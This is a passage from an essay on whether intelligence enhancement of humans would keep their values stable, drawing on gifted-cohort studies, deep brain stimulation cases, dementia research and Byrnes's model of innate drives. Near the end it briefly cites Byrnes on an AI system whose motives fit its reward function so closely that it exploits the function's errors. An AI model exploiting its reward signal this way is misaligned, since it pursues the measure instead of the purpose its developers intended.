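Clever people also tend to be somewhat more patient. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies in 2008 and found a correlation of 0.23 between intelligence and willingness to wait for a larger reward. Bradley Ruffle and Yossef Tobol tested honesty by having Israeli soldiers roll a die in private and report the number, with each point they reported earning them half an hour of extra leave. Soldiers with higher scores on the army's entrance tests were more honest on average.

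Cooperation is harder to interpret. Eugenio Proto, Aldo Rustichini and Andis Sofianos sorted people into groups by intelligence and had them play a game in which a player can gain now by cheating a partner but loses later if the partner stops cooperating. Cooperation rose with experience in the more intelligent groups and declined in the others. But cooperating is good strategy in that game because the partner can retaliate. More intelligent players may cooperate only because they see this sooner, in which case they would have no reason to cooperate with people too weak to punish them.

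The soldiers' honesty is more reassuring, because no partner could retaliate against a liar. Still, a few hours of leave is a small temptation.

### Intelligence without wisdom

In *HIA and X-risk part 2*, Benson-Tilsen compares civilisation to the three-year-old in his example, who has an adult's strength but not an adult's self-control. People already endanger themselves by developing technology competently but unwisely. If wisdom varies independently of IQ, enhancement that raises IQ will make them more competent but no wiser.

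How bad this would be depends on how strongly IQ and wisdom are linked, and why. If, for illustration, the correlation is 0.3 and raising IQ also raises wisdom at that rate, a gain of 7 SD in IQ would add about 2 SD of wisdom. But if the correlation exists only because good homes foster both, editing a child's genes for IQ would add no wisdom. Nobody knows the true correlation, partly because no test of wisdom is as well established as the IQ test. One reader of Benson-Tilsen's essay thought wisdom was probably easier to teach than other forms of intelligence, but harder to raise through genes.

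Another reader, who claimed an IQ of about 145, made the worry more concrete by calculating that some 11 million people must be cleverer. (Someone objected that this was too high, and one recalculation gave about a million.) The reader said that almost none of these people are trying to prevent an AI catastrophe, and that the mathematician Terence Tao isn't either. The reader concluded that intelligence does surprisingly little for "strategic competence", roughly the ability to see which problems matter most and act on them. Benson-Tilsen called it a good question. He still expected to conclude that enhancement is very valuable, but thought it would also be important for enhanced children to have good parents and a healthy intellectual culture.

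The gifted fifty-year-olds fit the reader's description, though someone who doesn't share the reader's view of AI could reply that Tao has better things to do. About a fifth had reached positions like a tenured professorship at a research university or a top job in a very large company, and most of them cared chiefly about their families. If enhanced people turn out the same way, their values won't have gone wrong, but most of them won't devote their lives to making AI safe. The plan's supporters would still have to find the few who want to.

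### From 3.7 to 7 standard deviations

The studies suggest that values change little with ability up to about 3.7 SD. To see how far this trend can be extended, suppose researchers had measured kindness in the top 1 in 100 and the top 1 in 10,000, and found the same average in both. With 1,159 people in one group and 334 in the other, the true averages could still differ by about 0.12 SD in either direction. The second group is about 1.3 SD more able on average, so kindness could rise or fall by up to 0.09 SD for each SD of ability. Over the remaining three SD to the target, that adds up to less than 0.3 SD, about as large as the differences people meet among their neighbours every day.

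Random error in the samples is therefore a minor problem. The assumption of a straight line is a larger one, because we can't tell from the data whether the line bends after 4 SD. The untested stretch from 3.7 to 7 SD is almost as long as the distance from an average person to the top 1 in 10,000.

If values do change as ability increases, the change may well come only above the range that researchers have studied, because the social checks that Benson-Tilsen expects to weaken still work on a person at 3.7 SD. If people stay kind partly because of those checks, their values could look steady across that range and then change quickly beyond it.

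The evidence is much better for smaller gains. A child of average intelligence who gained 50 IQ points would be comparable to people whose lives researchers have followed for decades, while a child who would have been a genius anyway would reach a level nobody has reached before. Even the modest plan of Yudkowsky and Soares, which calls for people somewhat beyond von Neumann, starts at the limit of what has been observed.

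### Who answered, and who raised them

Some people stopped answering the surveys. In the ablest group, 80 percent of the men and 93 percent of the women replied at 23, but only 69 percent of the group replied at 50. People who replied had SAT scores fairly similar to those of people who didn't, but nobody knows whether their values were similar. Someone who despises his old classmates, or is in prison, is presumably less likely to fill in a long questionnaire. If 2 percent of those who replied had become ruthless, and 20 percent of those who didn't, the true rate would be 7.6 percent, almost four times the rate among those who replied.

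The Study of Mathematically Precocious Youth's *Study Updates* (2026) announces that another survey of the groups from the 1970s will begin in January 2027. The oldest members will then be in their late sixties. Many will have retired, so the researchers could learn what they care about when work no longer takes up most of their week.

The children were unusual in more than ability. They joined the study because their schools tested them and their families agreed to an extra exam. Almost all of the ablest group were white or Asian, and four in five were boys. Brilliant children from violent homes or bad schools were less likely to take part, so the study may overstate the link between high ability and a decent life.

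Engineered children would come from an unusual set of families too. Benson-Tilsen suggests that the first parents to use the technology might be overconfident, scornful of rules, or keen to recruit their children to a cause. He also worries that if enhancement is controversial, other people may persecute the children, who could become antisocial or selfish in response. By contrast, the parents of the gifted twelve-year-olds had mostly just wanted a child, and other people had no reason to fear how those children were conceived.

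Like the lottery winners, exceptionally gifted people live among ordinary people, who may help keep their values steady. About 34,000 Americans are in the top 1 in 10,000 in ability, enough to meet one another at Harvard or Stanford but far too few to set the rules for everyone else.

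## Changes in personality and values after brain stimulation and neurosurgery

To learn how physical changes to the brain affect an adult's values, researchers have to study patients. Some have electrodes implanted in a diseased brain, some have tumours that press on healthy tissue, and some have dementias that destroy regions people need in order to care about each other. Relatives who knew the patients beforehand can usually describe how they changed.

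### How deep brain stimulation works

In deep brain stimulation, a surgeon passes thin electrodes into a small cluster of cells deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to battery-powered stimulators below the collarbones. Doctors can later adjust the voltage, the length and frequency of the pulses, and which contacts along each electrode deliver them. They can also switch the current off to compare the same patient with and without stimulation.

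Most patients who receive deep brain stimulation have Parkinson's disease, which kills cells that make dopamine, a chemical the brain uses in both movement and reward. Drugs that replace dopamine relieve the stiffness and tremor for some years, then work less well and start to cause involuntary movements. Surgeons can then stimulate the subthalamic nucleus, which helps control movement. They have done this for more than thirty years, according to *Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subthalamic Nucleus Modulates Reward-Related Behavior*, and it works well enough for doctors to lower the drug dose. Surgeons also treat severe obsessive-compulsive disorder (OCD) and, more experimentally, depression by stimulating the nucleus accumbens, which helps process rewards, or nearby areas.

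The subthalamic nucleus helps control movement, but its lower part also connects to circuits for emotion and motivation, and the stimulation current spreads beyond the cells doctors target. *A multicenter double-blind randomized crossover study*, a plan for a Dutch trial, mentions three patients who became severely apathetic after the operation. They recovered fully when their doctors moved the stimulation to a contact slightly higher on the same electrode, so a shift of a few millimetres can apparently determine whether someone has the motivation to act. Ulla, Thobois and colleagues describe a patient who became manic whenever the current fell mainly on the substantia nigra, just below the usual target.

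### The man who chose the psychiatric ward

*Manipulation of mental competence* (2004) describes a 62-year-old Dutch man with Parkinson's disease who had electrodes in his subthalamic nucleus for three years. He became manic, believed he was a great man, ran up serious debts and could no longer make sensible decisions. A mood stabiliser didn't help. When his doctors adjusted the current, his judgement came back, but his Parkinson's symptoms became so bad that he couldn't leave his bed. The doctors found no setting that avoided both problems.

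He could therefore live in a nursing home with a clear mind but severe physical disability, or in a psychiatric ward, manic but able to move and look after himself. His doctors considered him competent while the current was off, so they asked him then. He chose the ward and was admitted under a legal order.

His mania was value drift the first time, if it changed his values at all, because he had neither chosen nor expected it. The second time, he chose it knowing what it was like. He probably didn't endorse the plans he would make while manic, but he seems to have accepted them so that he could walk.

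The doctors could easily decide which version of the man to believe, because only one was competent. They couldn't use competence to decide in the case of an enhanced woman whose values had shifted. She would do better than her earlier self on any test of competence, and she could explain at length why her new priorities were an improvement.

Even an unhealthy change can be hard for the patient to detect. *Hypomania as an adverse effect of subthalamic nucleus stimulation* (2006) describes two people with Parkinson's who moved far better after surgery and had no complaints, although their families did. Both patients had become hypomanic, or mildly manic, and were unaware of it until their doctors adjusted the stimulation current and the hypomania went away.

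Switching off the stimulation doesn't always reverse its effects. *Persistence of Mania After Cessation of Stimulation Following Subthalamic Deep Brain Stimulation* reports a patient with no personal or family history of bipolar disorder who stayed manic long after doctors stopped the stimulation.

### Johnny Cash

A manic man's spending sprees are symptoms of an illness, so it would be a stretch to call them his new values. *A case of musical preference for Johnny Cash following deep brain stimulation* (Mantione, Figee and Denys, 2014) describes a stranger case, in which the patient was well after treatment. Mr B. had suffered from OCD for 46 years. In December 2006, surgeons implanted electrodes aimed at his nucleus accumbens. Within six months of stimulation, with behavioural therapy added, his symptoms went from extremely severe to mild. He felt calm and confident, and started calling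 himself "Mr. B. II".

Mr B. had never cared much about music. For decades he had liked the Beatles, songs in Dutch and, most of all, the Rolling Stones. About half a year after the operation he happened to hear "Ring of Fire" on the radio, and it moved him deeply. He bought all of Johnny Cash's CDs and DVDs and for years played almost nothing else, without tiring of it. But whenever his stimulators ran down or accidentally switched off, he ignored Cash without realising it and went back to the music he had liked for forty years.

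Mantione and colleagues do not think the music was simply a new obsession, because Mr B. enjoyed it and felt no distress when something stopped him from listening. They take the return of his old tastes as a sign that the current directly caused the new one. They also mention that the effect may have been less direct. Mr B. said that listening to Cash made him feel like the hero of a film, which suited his new confidence. If that confidence faded as the batteries ran down, his old tastes might have returned for that reason.

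Few people would call this a loss. Mr B. didn't choose to become a Johnny Cash fan, but his earlier self would presumably have been puzzled rather than appalled, so the change isn't clearly value drift. A pessimist should worry that it had so little to do with the purpose of the treatment. His doctors wanted to relieve his anxiety, and nobody could have predicted that he would also stop liking the Rolling Stones. *Proceedings of the Fourth Annual Deep Brain Stimulation Think Tank* discusses another OCD patient with electrodes in the nucleus accumbens, a woman who also stopped smoking and lost a lot of weight, though nobody could tell whether the stimulation was responsible.

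### A tumour in the frontal lobe

In 2003, the neurologists Jeffrey Burns and Russell Swerdlow published the case of a 40-year-old schoolteacher with an egg-sized tumour pressing on his right frontal lobe. CBS News' *Tumor Goes, So Does Bad Behavior* describes him as a charming and intelligent man who had made sexual advances to his stepdaughter. In hospital he leered at the nurses and talked about raping his landlady. After surgeons removed the tumour, his sexual interest in children and his lewd behaviour faded.

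Burns told CBS News that the tumour might have "released some pre-existing urges". If so, the man had wanted these things all along and had lost the ability to restrain himself. Alternatively, the tumour may have given him a new desire. Similar cases mostly point to lost restraint, since many of these patients also steal, overeat or fly into rages. But among 26 of them whose earlier sexual interests were on record, 21 had shown no sexual interest in children before the damage. Such records are weak evidence, because they would miss any urge a patient had kept hidden.

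If the schoolteacher lost only his restraint, he may still have believed that what he was doing was wrong. His values would then have survived but stopped guiding his choices, which would have been no better for his stepdaughter than if they had disappeared. The case also shows that a high IQ gives little protection against losing self-control, because a man can be articulate and clever while the brain tissue that restrains his urges is failing.

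### Moving better and getting on worse

Journals favor striking cases, so doctors have to follow every patient they operate on to find out what usually happens. *Neurosurgery in Parkinson disease* (2006) did this with 29 people, using questionnaires and long interviews before the operation and again 18 to 24 months after it. They moved much better, their quality of life had improved, and their thinking had not changed significantly. But there was conflict in 17 of 24 couples, and only 9 of the 16 patients who had been working before the operation went back to work.

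Stimulation may have altered some of these patients, but the changes could also come from struggling with the demands of a normal life after years of illness. Baertschi, Flores Alves Dos Santos and colleagues examine this kind of explanation in *The burden of normality as a model of psychosocial adjustment*. For example, a wife may have spent the last ten years of a twenty-year marriage nursing her husband. When he can suddenly dress himself and drive, they both have to work out their relationship again.

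This is the closest thing in medicine to a sudden gain in ability, and many of the couples fared rather badly. It suggests that an adult who became much more intelligent within a year might fall out with their spouse even if their values stayed the same. However, the study had no comparison group, so we don't know how many of the couples would have quarrelled anyway.

Studies of larger groups of patients show change in both directions. *Predictors of short-term impulsive and compulsive behaviour after subthalamic stimulation* followed 55 people with Parkinson's for six months after surgery. Impulsive and compulsive behaviour got noticeably worse in 15 of them (27.3 percent), got noticeably better in 16 (29.1 percent), and changed little in the other 24. *Deep Brain Stimulation: In Search of Reliable Instruments* summarises an earlier study by Houeto and colleagues, which reported that personality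 traits had improved in 35 percent of patients and worsened in another 35 percent. Different questionnaires gave different results, and one study by the same group found no change in personality traits.

In the interviews for *Parkinson's Disease and Deep Brain Stimulation Have an Impact on My Life*, a few patients and relatives said the patient had become more impulsive, selfish, impatient or easily moved to tears. Some of these changes passed within months and others stayed. Some were stronger versions of traits that had appeared earlier in the disease. The American patients in *Perspectives on Deep Brain Stimulation and Its Earlier Use for Parkinson's Disease*, however, didn't think that the treatment had affected their relationships. Their view is only limited reassurance, because the families of the two hypomanic patients saw things differently from the patients themselves.

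### A randomized trial

The best evidence comes from EARLYSTIM, a trial at 17 hospitals in France and Germany that randomly assigned 251 people with Parkinson's to deep brain stimulation plus drugs or to drugs alone. The patients were 60 or younger and had experienced complications from the drugs for less than three years. After two years, according to *Earlier Intervention with Deep Brain Stimulation for Parkinson's Disease*, movement scores had improved by 53 percent with stimulation and 4 percent without. Quality of life had improved by 26 percent with stimulation and worsened slightly without it.

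*Behavioural outcomes of subthalamic stimulation and medical therapy versus medical therapy alone* (Lhommee, Wojtecki and colleagues, 2018) reports on patients' behaviour, especially behaviour that doctors associate with too much dopamine, such as compulsive gambling, shopping and sex.

| Change over two years | Stimulation plus drugs (124 people) | Drugs alone (127 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Dose of Parkinson's drugs | Down 39 percent | Up 21 percent |
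| Score for behaviour linked to excess dopamine | Down 1.26 points | Up 1.12 points |
| Score for swings in mood and mental state | Down 0.65 points | Down 0.02 points |
| Stopped taking antidepressants | 12 people | 4 people |
| Started taking antipsychotic drugs | 1 person | 9 people |
| Died by suicide | 2 people | 1 person |

Apathy and depression changed by similar amounts in the two groups, and three suicides are too few to compare. On the whole, patients with brain electrodes behaved better than those without. The 2.4-point gap in the dopamine score is not large on a scale that runs to 56, but it is very unlikely to be due to chance.

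The trial also shows that a story about a single patient can be misleading. Patients who took only drugs became more impulsive on average over the two years. If one of the surgical patients had taken up gambling in that time, his family would naturally have blamed the electrodes, though he might well have done the same without them.

In Lhommee and colleagues' study, everyone knew who had had the operation, which could have biased the ratings. Medtronic, which makes stimulators, partly funded the work. The scale measures conduct and mood rather than values, so it would detect that a man had gambled away his savings but might not detect that he had quietly stopped caring about his brother.

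### What causes the changes

In 2018 Frederic Gilbert, John Noel Viaña and Christian Ineichen argued that ethicists had built a large literature about personality change after deep brain stimulation on very little evidence. *Evidence-Based Neuroethics, Deep Brain Stimulation and Personality* (Pugh, Pycroft and colleagues, 2018) reports that they found significant evidence linking stimulation to changes in personality, identity or related traits in only 12.5 percent of the first-hand studies, and that none of the eight studies that had investigated such changes had a control group. This matters in practice because people who fear becoming someone else may refuse an operation that would help them. About a tenth of patients report this fear before surgery.

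Pugh and colleagues agree that personality changes are relatively rare, and that ethicists have discussed them more because they are philosophically interesting than because doctors see them often. But they doubt that the trials Gilbert's team called for could always show whether the current directly causes a change. Suppose a man walks well and becomes self-absorbed when the current is on, and is stiff and considerate when it is off. The current may be acting directly on his motives, or he may be self-absorbed because he can finally go out on his own and wants to make up for ten lost years.

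To decide between these explanations, researchers would need patients who had recovered just as much without stimulation. Such patients are very hard to find because doctors mostly offer the operation to people whom no other treatment has helped.

Parkinson's drugs and the disease itself also make it harder to tell which changes the surgery caused. Doctors usually lower the dose after surgery, which can end a gambling habit that the drugs had caused, and this probably explains a good part of the improvement in EARLYSTIM. The disease also changes people by itself. James Parkinson wrote in his original description that it left "the senses and intellect" uninjured, but *Pragmatism and the Importance of Interdisciplinary Teams in Investigating Personality Changes* points out that he was wrong. The disease damages brain regions involved in emotion, restraint and judgement, so a patient's personality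 may already have changed considerably before the operation.

Each cause has some evidence in its favour. The three apathetic patients recovered when their doctors moved the current a short way up the electrode, which relief from disability or a change of drugs would not easily explain. A slow worsening in people who never had surgery, as in EARLYSTIM's other group, must come from the disease or its drugs. Relief from disability is the most natural explanation for the couples' quarrels. But in most patients all of these change within a few months of each other, so nobody can say how much each contributed.

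Deep brain stimulation for OCD is meant to change how a person thinks and feels, so a change in personality can be part of getting better. *Phenomenological Changes Associated with Deep Brain Stimulation for Obsessive Compulsive Disorder* argues that patients whose obsessive thoughts recede can act more in line with their own desires. For example, a woman who hated washing her hands for six hours a day may become able to spend time with her children. If she had wanted that all along, her values are unchanged and she can act on them again. The title of *Becoming more oneself*, which draws on the experiences of 18 OCD patients, refers to the same possibility.

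The dispute continues, partly because its participants are not always arguing about the same thing. *Deep Brain Stimulation: Psychological and Neuroethical Perspectives*, a 2025 review, notes that scholars still do not agree on how to define personality.

Pugh and colleagues think it matters little morally whether a change comes from the stimulation or from the patient's recovery. That seems right for a patient's wife, but the cause matters a great deal to anyone planning to enhance healthy people. If the changes come from disturbing particular circuits, engineers could try to avoid those circuits, but if they come from suddenly being able to do more, every enhancement method that works will cause them.

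Pugh and colleagues also point out that a stimulator usually runs all the time, so it is already influencing the patient's brain when he considers whether to keep it on. A pill wears off, so a patient takes each new dose when the last one is at its weakest, and he can tell what he is like without it. Some patients can adjust the stimulator's current themselves, which raises further problems. An enhanced adult would always be judging the enhancement while under its influence, and would be unable to switch it off.

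### Frontotemporal dementia

Stimulation usually changes people only a little, but damage to the front of the brain can change them far more. The ventromedial prefrontal cortex, low in the middle of the frontal lobes, seems to be the part that matters most for conduct. People with damage there can often pass an intelligence test and explain what a decent person would do, yet make ruinous decisions and show little concern for those they hurt. The most famous patient with frontal damage is Phineas Gage, a railway foreman. In 1848 an explosion drove an iron bar through his head, and his doctor reported that he had become rude and unreliable. Gage later worked for years as a coach driver in Chile, so he may have recovered much of his self-control.

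Frontotemporal dementia gradually damages this region and neighbouring areas. According to *The neurobiology of moral sense*, about half of patients behave in sociopathic ways. They lose empathy and break social rules they had followed all their lives, often early in the disease, while their memory and sense of direction stay fairly good. They also lose awareness of how they are behaving.

*Moral decision-making in patients with neurodegenerative diseases*, a 2026 systematic review, reports that people with the behavioural form of this dementia are unusually willing to harm one person to save several. They also tend to see accidental harm as deliberate and failed attempts to hurt someone as acceptable. The review attributes these judgements mainly to a loss of emotional response and empathy, not to a general decline in reasoning. This is some medical evidence for Vladimir Slepnev's claim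 that gut feelings keep reasoning in check, because these patients still reason about outcomes after their feelings have weakened.

It is less certain that these patients have lost their concern for others. Answers to imaginary dilemmas are weak evidence of motive, since someone who would sacrifice one stranger to save five may care about the five. Antoniou, Hausermann and colleagues (2023), in *Moral reasoning through the eyes of persons with behavioral variant frontotemporal dementia*, treat the loss of concern as an assumption that needs testing, and they studied how patients themselves explain and experience such choices.

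### What relatives notice

Nina Strohminger and Shaun Nichols studied which kinds of mental damage make a person seem like somebody else. For *Neurodegeneration and Identity*, they surveyed 248 people, mostly patients' spouses and partners. The patients had frontotemporal dementia, Alzheimer's disease, or amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), which mainly destroys control over movement. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Others See Our Identity Depends on Moral Traits, Not Memory*, respondents rated the patient's symptoms and how much the patient had changed on 30 traits. They also answered questions such as "Do you feel like you still know who the patient is?"

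Frontotemporal dementia did the most to make patients seem like different people, and ALS did the least. Differences in how well patients could still function didn't explain this. Changes in moral traits were strongly linked to the sense that the patient was no longer the same person, whereas memory loss and depression had no measurable effect. Language problems had some effect, perhaps because relatives have little to judge by when a patient can't talk. Relatives who felt that the patient was no longer the same person also said that their relationship had suffered.

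A wife who says that her husband isn't the man she married may only mean that he behaves very differently. *The moral self and moral duties*, which studies how people judge imagined changes such as a brain transplant, acknowledges that its design can't fully separate judgements of identity from judgements of similarity. This hardly matters here, because the relatives noticed moral change and thought it more serious than forgetting, whatever they meant about identity.

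This makes relatives a useful safeguard for enhanced adults, since they know what the person was like and can see changes the person can't. But the patients in these studies had become ruder, colder or more reckless in ways anyone would recognise. A husband might not notice if his wife stopped caring about strangers but was still gentle with him.

### From repairing brains to improving them

The clinical cases show that a person's desires, and her control over them, depend on particular brain circuits. Disturbing these circuits can take away ambition, restraint or concern for others while leaving intelligence intact. This fits Benson-Tilsen's warning that brain emulation could go wrong by copying the structures beneath the cortex badly. Transplanted neurons and dense implants could carry a similar risk, even if the surgeons meant only to improve someone's memory.

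Most patients who have deep brain stimulation seem to keep their values. Both sides of the dispute agree that large changes are rare, and in EARLYSTIM behaviour improved on average. This evidence doesn't settle the question, though, because the studies assessed symptoms and conduct. In none of them did patients take a test like the Study of Values before the operation and again ten years later.

Healthy volunteers might do worse than patients. Part of the improvement in EARLYSTIM came from undoing harm, since the operation let people take less of a drug that was making them reckless. Healthy volunteers have no such harm to undo, so they would face the risks of surgery without this benefit. A neurologist also knows to stop adjusting the treatment when the tremor stops, and can ask whether the patient is more like he was before he fell ill, but someone trying to become smarter than any human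 has ever been has no such earlier state to compare with.

Enhanced people might also fare better than these patients. Parkinson's disease damages some of the same regions that regulate mood and impulses, and a healthy brain may tolerate interference that a damaged one can't. Some proposed enhancements, such as editing many genes that each have a tiny effect, would be gentler than an electric current. None of these patients became much more intelligent, as an enhanced adult would. The comparison fails almost completely for an engineered embryo, because she would have no earlier personality for relatives to compare with her later one.

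Rare changes would still matter in a small group with a lot of power. Suppose researchers had examined the values of all 124 EARLYSTIM patients with electrodes and found no serious change. The true rate could still be as high as 2.4 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, there is about a 62 percent chance that at least one member of a team of forty enhanced scientists would have a serious change in values.

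## Whether innate drives would hold values steady in an enhanced brain

If motives depend on particular brain circuits, an enhanced person's values might be safe as long as the enhancement leaves those circuits alone. Benson-Tilsen relies on this idea when he argues that an engineered child would still have most of what produces values in anyone else: a childhood, a stomach, a body with human sensations, "hardware empathy", and the basal ganglia, which are cell clusters deep in the brain that help people choose what to do. Yudkowsky and Soares likewise expect enhanced people to keep ordinary emotions, and the *If Anyone Builds It* supplement adds that other people could probably still understand those who were modestly smarter.

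Benson-Tilsen also lists limits that an AI wouldn't have. A human brain has to fit in a skull, and each person has one pair of hands and roughly one thread of attention, so people need others' help to get much done. They can improve their habits of thought but can't rewire their neurons by introspection. Engineers could add genetic variants or transplanted neurons a few at a time and observe the effects. If some variants turned out to be associated with sociopathy, parents could select against them, though he finds this icky and wants extreme caution.

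Most of these limits affect how much one person can do, or how fast, rather than what she wants. Even a dictator, for example, can do only one person's physical work. Skull size may not limit intelligence much either. A 2015 meta-analysis by Jakob Pietschnig and colleagues found a correlation of 0.24 between IQ and brain volume. If that relationship stayed linear, people 7 SD above the mean in IQ would have brains about 1.7 SD larger than average, and about one person in twenty already has a brain that large.

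Childhood is the least fixed item on the list. Narvaez (2014), in *Neurobiology and the Development of Human Morality*, argues that changes in what people consider normal childrearing may already be altering the moral sense, which Darwin traced to parental and social instincts. Enhancement that let a girl outwit her parents at eight would change her childhood more than anything Narvaez has in mind.

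### A learning system and a steering system

To judge the claim, we need an account of how the hypothalamus could influence a person's views about justice. Steven Byrnes, a physicist turned AI safety researcher (Asterisk, *The Sweet Lesson of Neuroscience*), has proposed a detailed one. His *Intro to brain-like-AGI safety* (2022) divides the brain into two systems. One, the learning system, takes up more than 90 percent of the brain's volume and includes the cortex, striatum, amygdala and cerebellum. He thinks it produces random output early in life and becomes useful only through experience.

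The steering system consists mainly of the hypothalamus and brainstem, and genes specify what it does. It raises goosebumps in the cold and sends the learning system a reward signal when a hungry person eats. A squirrel and a human may learn in broadly similar ways, but a squirrel's steering system rewards burying nuts while a human's rewards social status. Byrnes says this comparison is oversimplified. The steering system can't represent debt or soy sauce, because people learn those concepts in the cortex.

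An innate drive therefore differs from a desire. In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes describes a desire as a learned concept that was active just before a reward and now seems good in itself. Both world peace and a nap can become desires in this way. Because the brain keeps learning, a desire lasts only while it predicts reward. A person whose ambition stops bringing her satisfaction, for example, will usually lose interest in it.

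Drives can also change how appealing a learned object is without any new learning. Mike Robinson and Kent Berridge taught rats that a certain lever meant a squirt of horribly salty water, and the rats began to avoid it. The researchers then used drugs to make the rats crave salt for the first time. When the lever next appeared, the rats ran to it and nibbled it, although they had never tasted salt while craving it. Byrnes built an early version of his model around this result in *Inner Alignment in Salt-Starved Rats*.

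Recent studies of brain cells fit the division into two systems. In *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, Chen and Macosko (2026) compare the numbers and types of neurons in atlases of the mouse brain. The cortex has a huge number of neurons but only a few types, whereas the hypothalamus and brainstem have far more types. They suggest that evolution enlarges the learning system by copying modules and extends the steering system by adding new cell types, each suited to a particular job. Their paper is a preprint, and it isn't an independent endorsement of Byrnes's theory because they thank him for the idea.

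Older evidence, which Björn Merker reviewed in 2007, comes from brains with almost no cortex. Rats that lose their cortex soon after birth still eat, play and mate. Merker also spent a week with five children, aged ten months to five years, who had lacked nearly all of their cortex since birth. They smiled, laughed, fussed, and preferred familiar people to strangers. He had no comparison group, and such children often keep small remnants of cortex. Still, his observations suggest that pleasure, distress and fondness for particular people need very little cortex. Considered concern for strangers presumably needs much more, since frontotemporal dementia seems to weaken that concern.

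### From a baby's glance to a stranger's welfare

The easiest way to assess Byrnes's model is to follow one value from birth. Several experiments have found that, within an hour of being born, babies turn their heads and eyes further to follow a face-like pattern than a scrambled one. Byrnes infers that the brainstem contains an innate face detector, though he isn't sure exactly where.

The baby then has to learn who people are. A five-year-old may hear her grandmother's name and miss her, even without seeing her face. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes explains this with learned predictors, mostly in and around the amygdala, that come to trigger the same innate reaction as seeing a face. Similarly, someone who fears spiders is frightened when a friend says there is one behind her. Few people would deny that reactions spread this way, and Byrnes is very confident of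 this part of his explanation.

Byrnes's explanation of sympathy is more speculative. He suggests that when the girl notices her brother crying, her brain briefly stops attending to her own bodily feelings, so the distress active in her cortex is her idea of how he feels. The steering system responds to that distress. If it classes her brother as a friend, his misery feels bad to her and his relief feels good. If it classes him as an enemy, she enjoys his misery and dislikes his relief. Nobody has found the cells that would do this. Byrnes calls the specific social circuits he proposes oversimplified at best, and the May 2026 version of his paper is still a preprint.

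Twenty years later, the girl reads about an earthquake and sends money to people she will never meet. Byrnes thinks a thought alone can trigger an innate reward, so the girl feels better when she imagines their relief. This last step is also conjecture, but some psychological evidence fits it. The Association for Psychological Science describes a study in which infants' pupils shrank both when they helped someone and when they watched someone else help, which suggests they cared about the person in need and not just about being the helper. The psychologist Paul Gilbert says in Scientific American's *The Evolution and Cultivation of Compassion for the Dark Side* that people came to use the mechanisms for noticing an infant's distress to care for friends, allies and strangers too.

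Neuroscientists know more about simpler social motives. In 2025, Ding Liu, Catherine Dulac and colleagues reported on two groups of hypothalamic neurons in mice. One group is active while a mouse is alone and drives it to seek company. The other is active when the mouse rejoins its companions and seems to signal that it has had enough company. The mice needed touch to satisfy this drive. Loneliness therefore seems to work somewhat like hunger, at least in mice. That supports the idea of a steering system with social drives, but it doesn't explain how people come to care about earthquake victims.

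### Old drives, new objects

Even if the model is right, it gives much more reason to expect stable drives than stable values. Byrnes cites a 2014 experiment by Inbal Ben-Ami Bartal and colleagues, who trapped one rat in a tube that another could open. Rats freed strangers of a familiar strain but not strangers of an unfamiliar one. Albino rats raised from birth among rats with black markings later freed strangers with black markings but not other albinos. These rats presumably had much the same innate drives as other albinos, but experience had taught them to help different animals.

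New concepts formed in the cortex could also change whom people sympathize with. An enhanced woman might start to think of a person as a process that many different machines could run, and begin to care about copies of herself. Or she might care less about ordinary people because they were so predictable that they seemed like clockwork. Byrnes thinks people already mistakenly sympathize too little in some cases and too much in others. They have ignored the suffering of slaves, and he thinks the engineer Blake Lemoine was wrong to try to help LaMDA, a Google chatbot.

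The drive for approval can attach to almost anything. A novice monk wins respect by fasting, and a warlord's son wins it by raiding. In a discussion of *Social drives 2*, one participant argued that a wish for approval can keep a norm going but can't explain how it started. The reply was that other causes first lead people to behave in a certain way, and approval then sustains the behavior. If that is right, a community of enhanced people could start with a minor peculiarity, perhaps a taste for risk, and their ordinary wish to be admired would preserve it.

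People can also override strong innate drives for the sake of ideas, even when those drives are intact. Bobby Sands, an Irish republican prisoner, refused food in 1981 and died after 66 days. His hunger presumably worked normally. On Byrnes's model, his cause had become linked to other drives, such as the wish for his comrades' respect, and these outweighed his hunger.

Evolution has already enlarged the learning system once. According to Byrnes, the telencephalon, which is mostly cortex and striatum, makes up 79 percent of a chimpanzee's brain and 87 percent of a human's. The ratio of telencephalon to the rest of the brain is therefore about 3.8 in chimpanzees and 6.7 in humans. Humans still feel hunger, fear and parental love, but they also take vows of celibacy and die for their countries, which no chimpanzee does. The steering system kept evolving as well, so we can't attribute all of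 these differences in behavior to a larger cortex.

Shared drives might still lead people back to similar values. Someone facing a strange choice, such as whether to switch off a computer full of creatures that seem sentient, can picture it in detail, notice how she feels, and reconsider. Byrnes argues that a concept like "human flourishing" extends well to unfamiliar cases because a person can check it against her own drives in this way each time. One reader estimated a 70 percent chance, roughly, that most people would reach fairly similar values after long reflection. He was unsure because the outcome may depend on how people reflect, and because drives may differ between people.

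Innate drives clearly differ between people in some cases. Byrnes has known a couple of high-functioning sociopaths well, and he thinks they lack some of the usual social instincts, though they understand the world competently. A better learning system wouldn't add a drive that was missing from the start.

### Serving a drive, avoiding it, or satisfying it cheaply

If an enhanced woman's drives stayed exactly as they were and only her learning system improved, she might simply serve those drives better. For example, she could act on ordinary sympathy for a dying friend by curing the friend's disease.

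Escaping her drives would be harder, because nobody can argue away a reward signal, but she can avoid triggering it. Byrnes points out that sympathy makes another person's suffering unpleasant, which gives people a reason to relieve it and also a reason not to notice it. They can look away, decide that the person deserves it, or persuade themselves that he is fine. Byrnes finds it more puzzling that people ever pay attention to a suffering friend. He suggests that they do so partly out of love and anxiety, and partly because they enjoy imagining that others will admire their compassion.

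She could also satisfy the drive without achieving what it is good for. Chen and Macosko argue that a powerful learning system will exploit its reward signals when the environment changes, as people do when they eat junk food. In *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, Byrnes describes a related danger for AI, in which a system's motives can fit its reward function so closely that it exploits the function's errors. Sympathy has an error of this kind because it responds to how well other people seem to be doing. A brilliant person who lived only with cheerful artificial companions might feel that everybody she knew was happy.

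Enhancement could make it easier both to help people and to find excuses not to. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a woman needs 4 units of effort to help a struggling neighbour and 5 to convince herself that he is all right, so she helps him. If enhancement cuts those figures to 2 and 1, she will make an excuse instead. Yudkowsky and Soares hope for the reverse, since they expect enhanced people to catch themselves rationalizing, which would make excuses harder to believe. Nobody knows whether people would improve faster at making excuses or at catching them.

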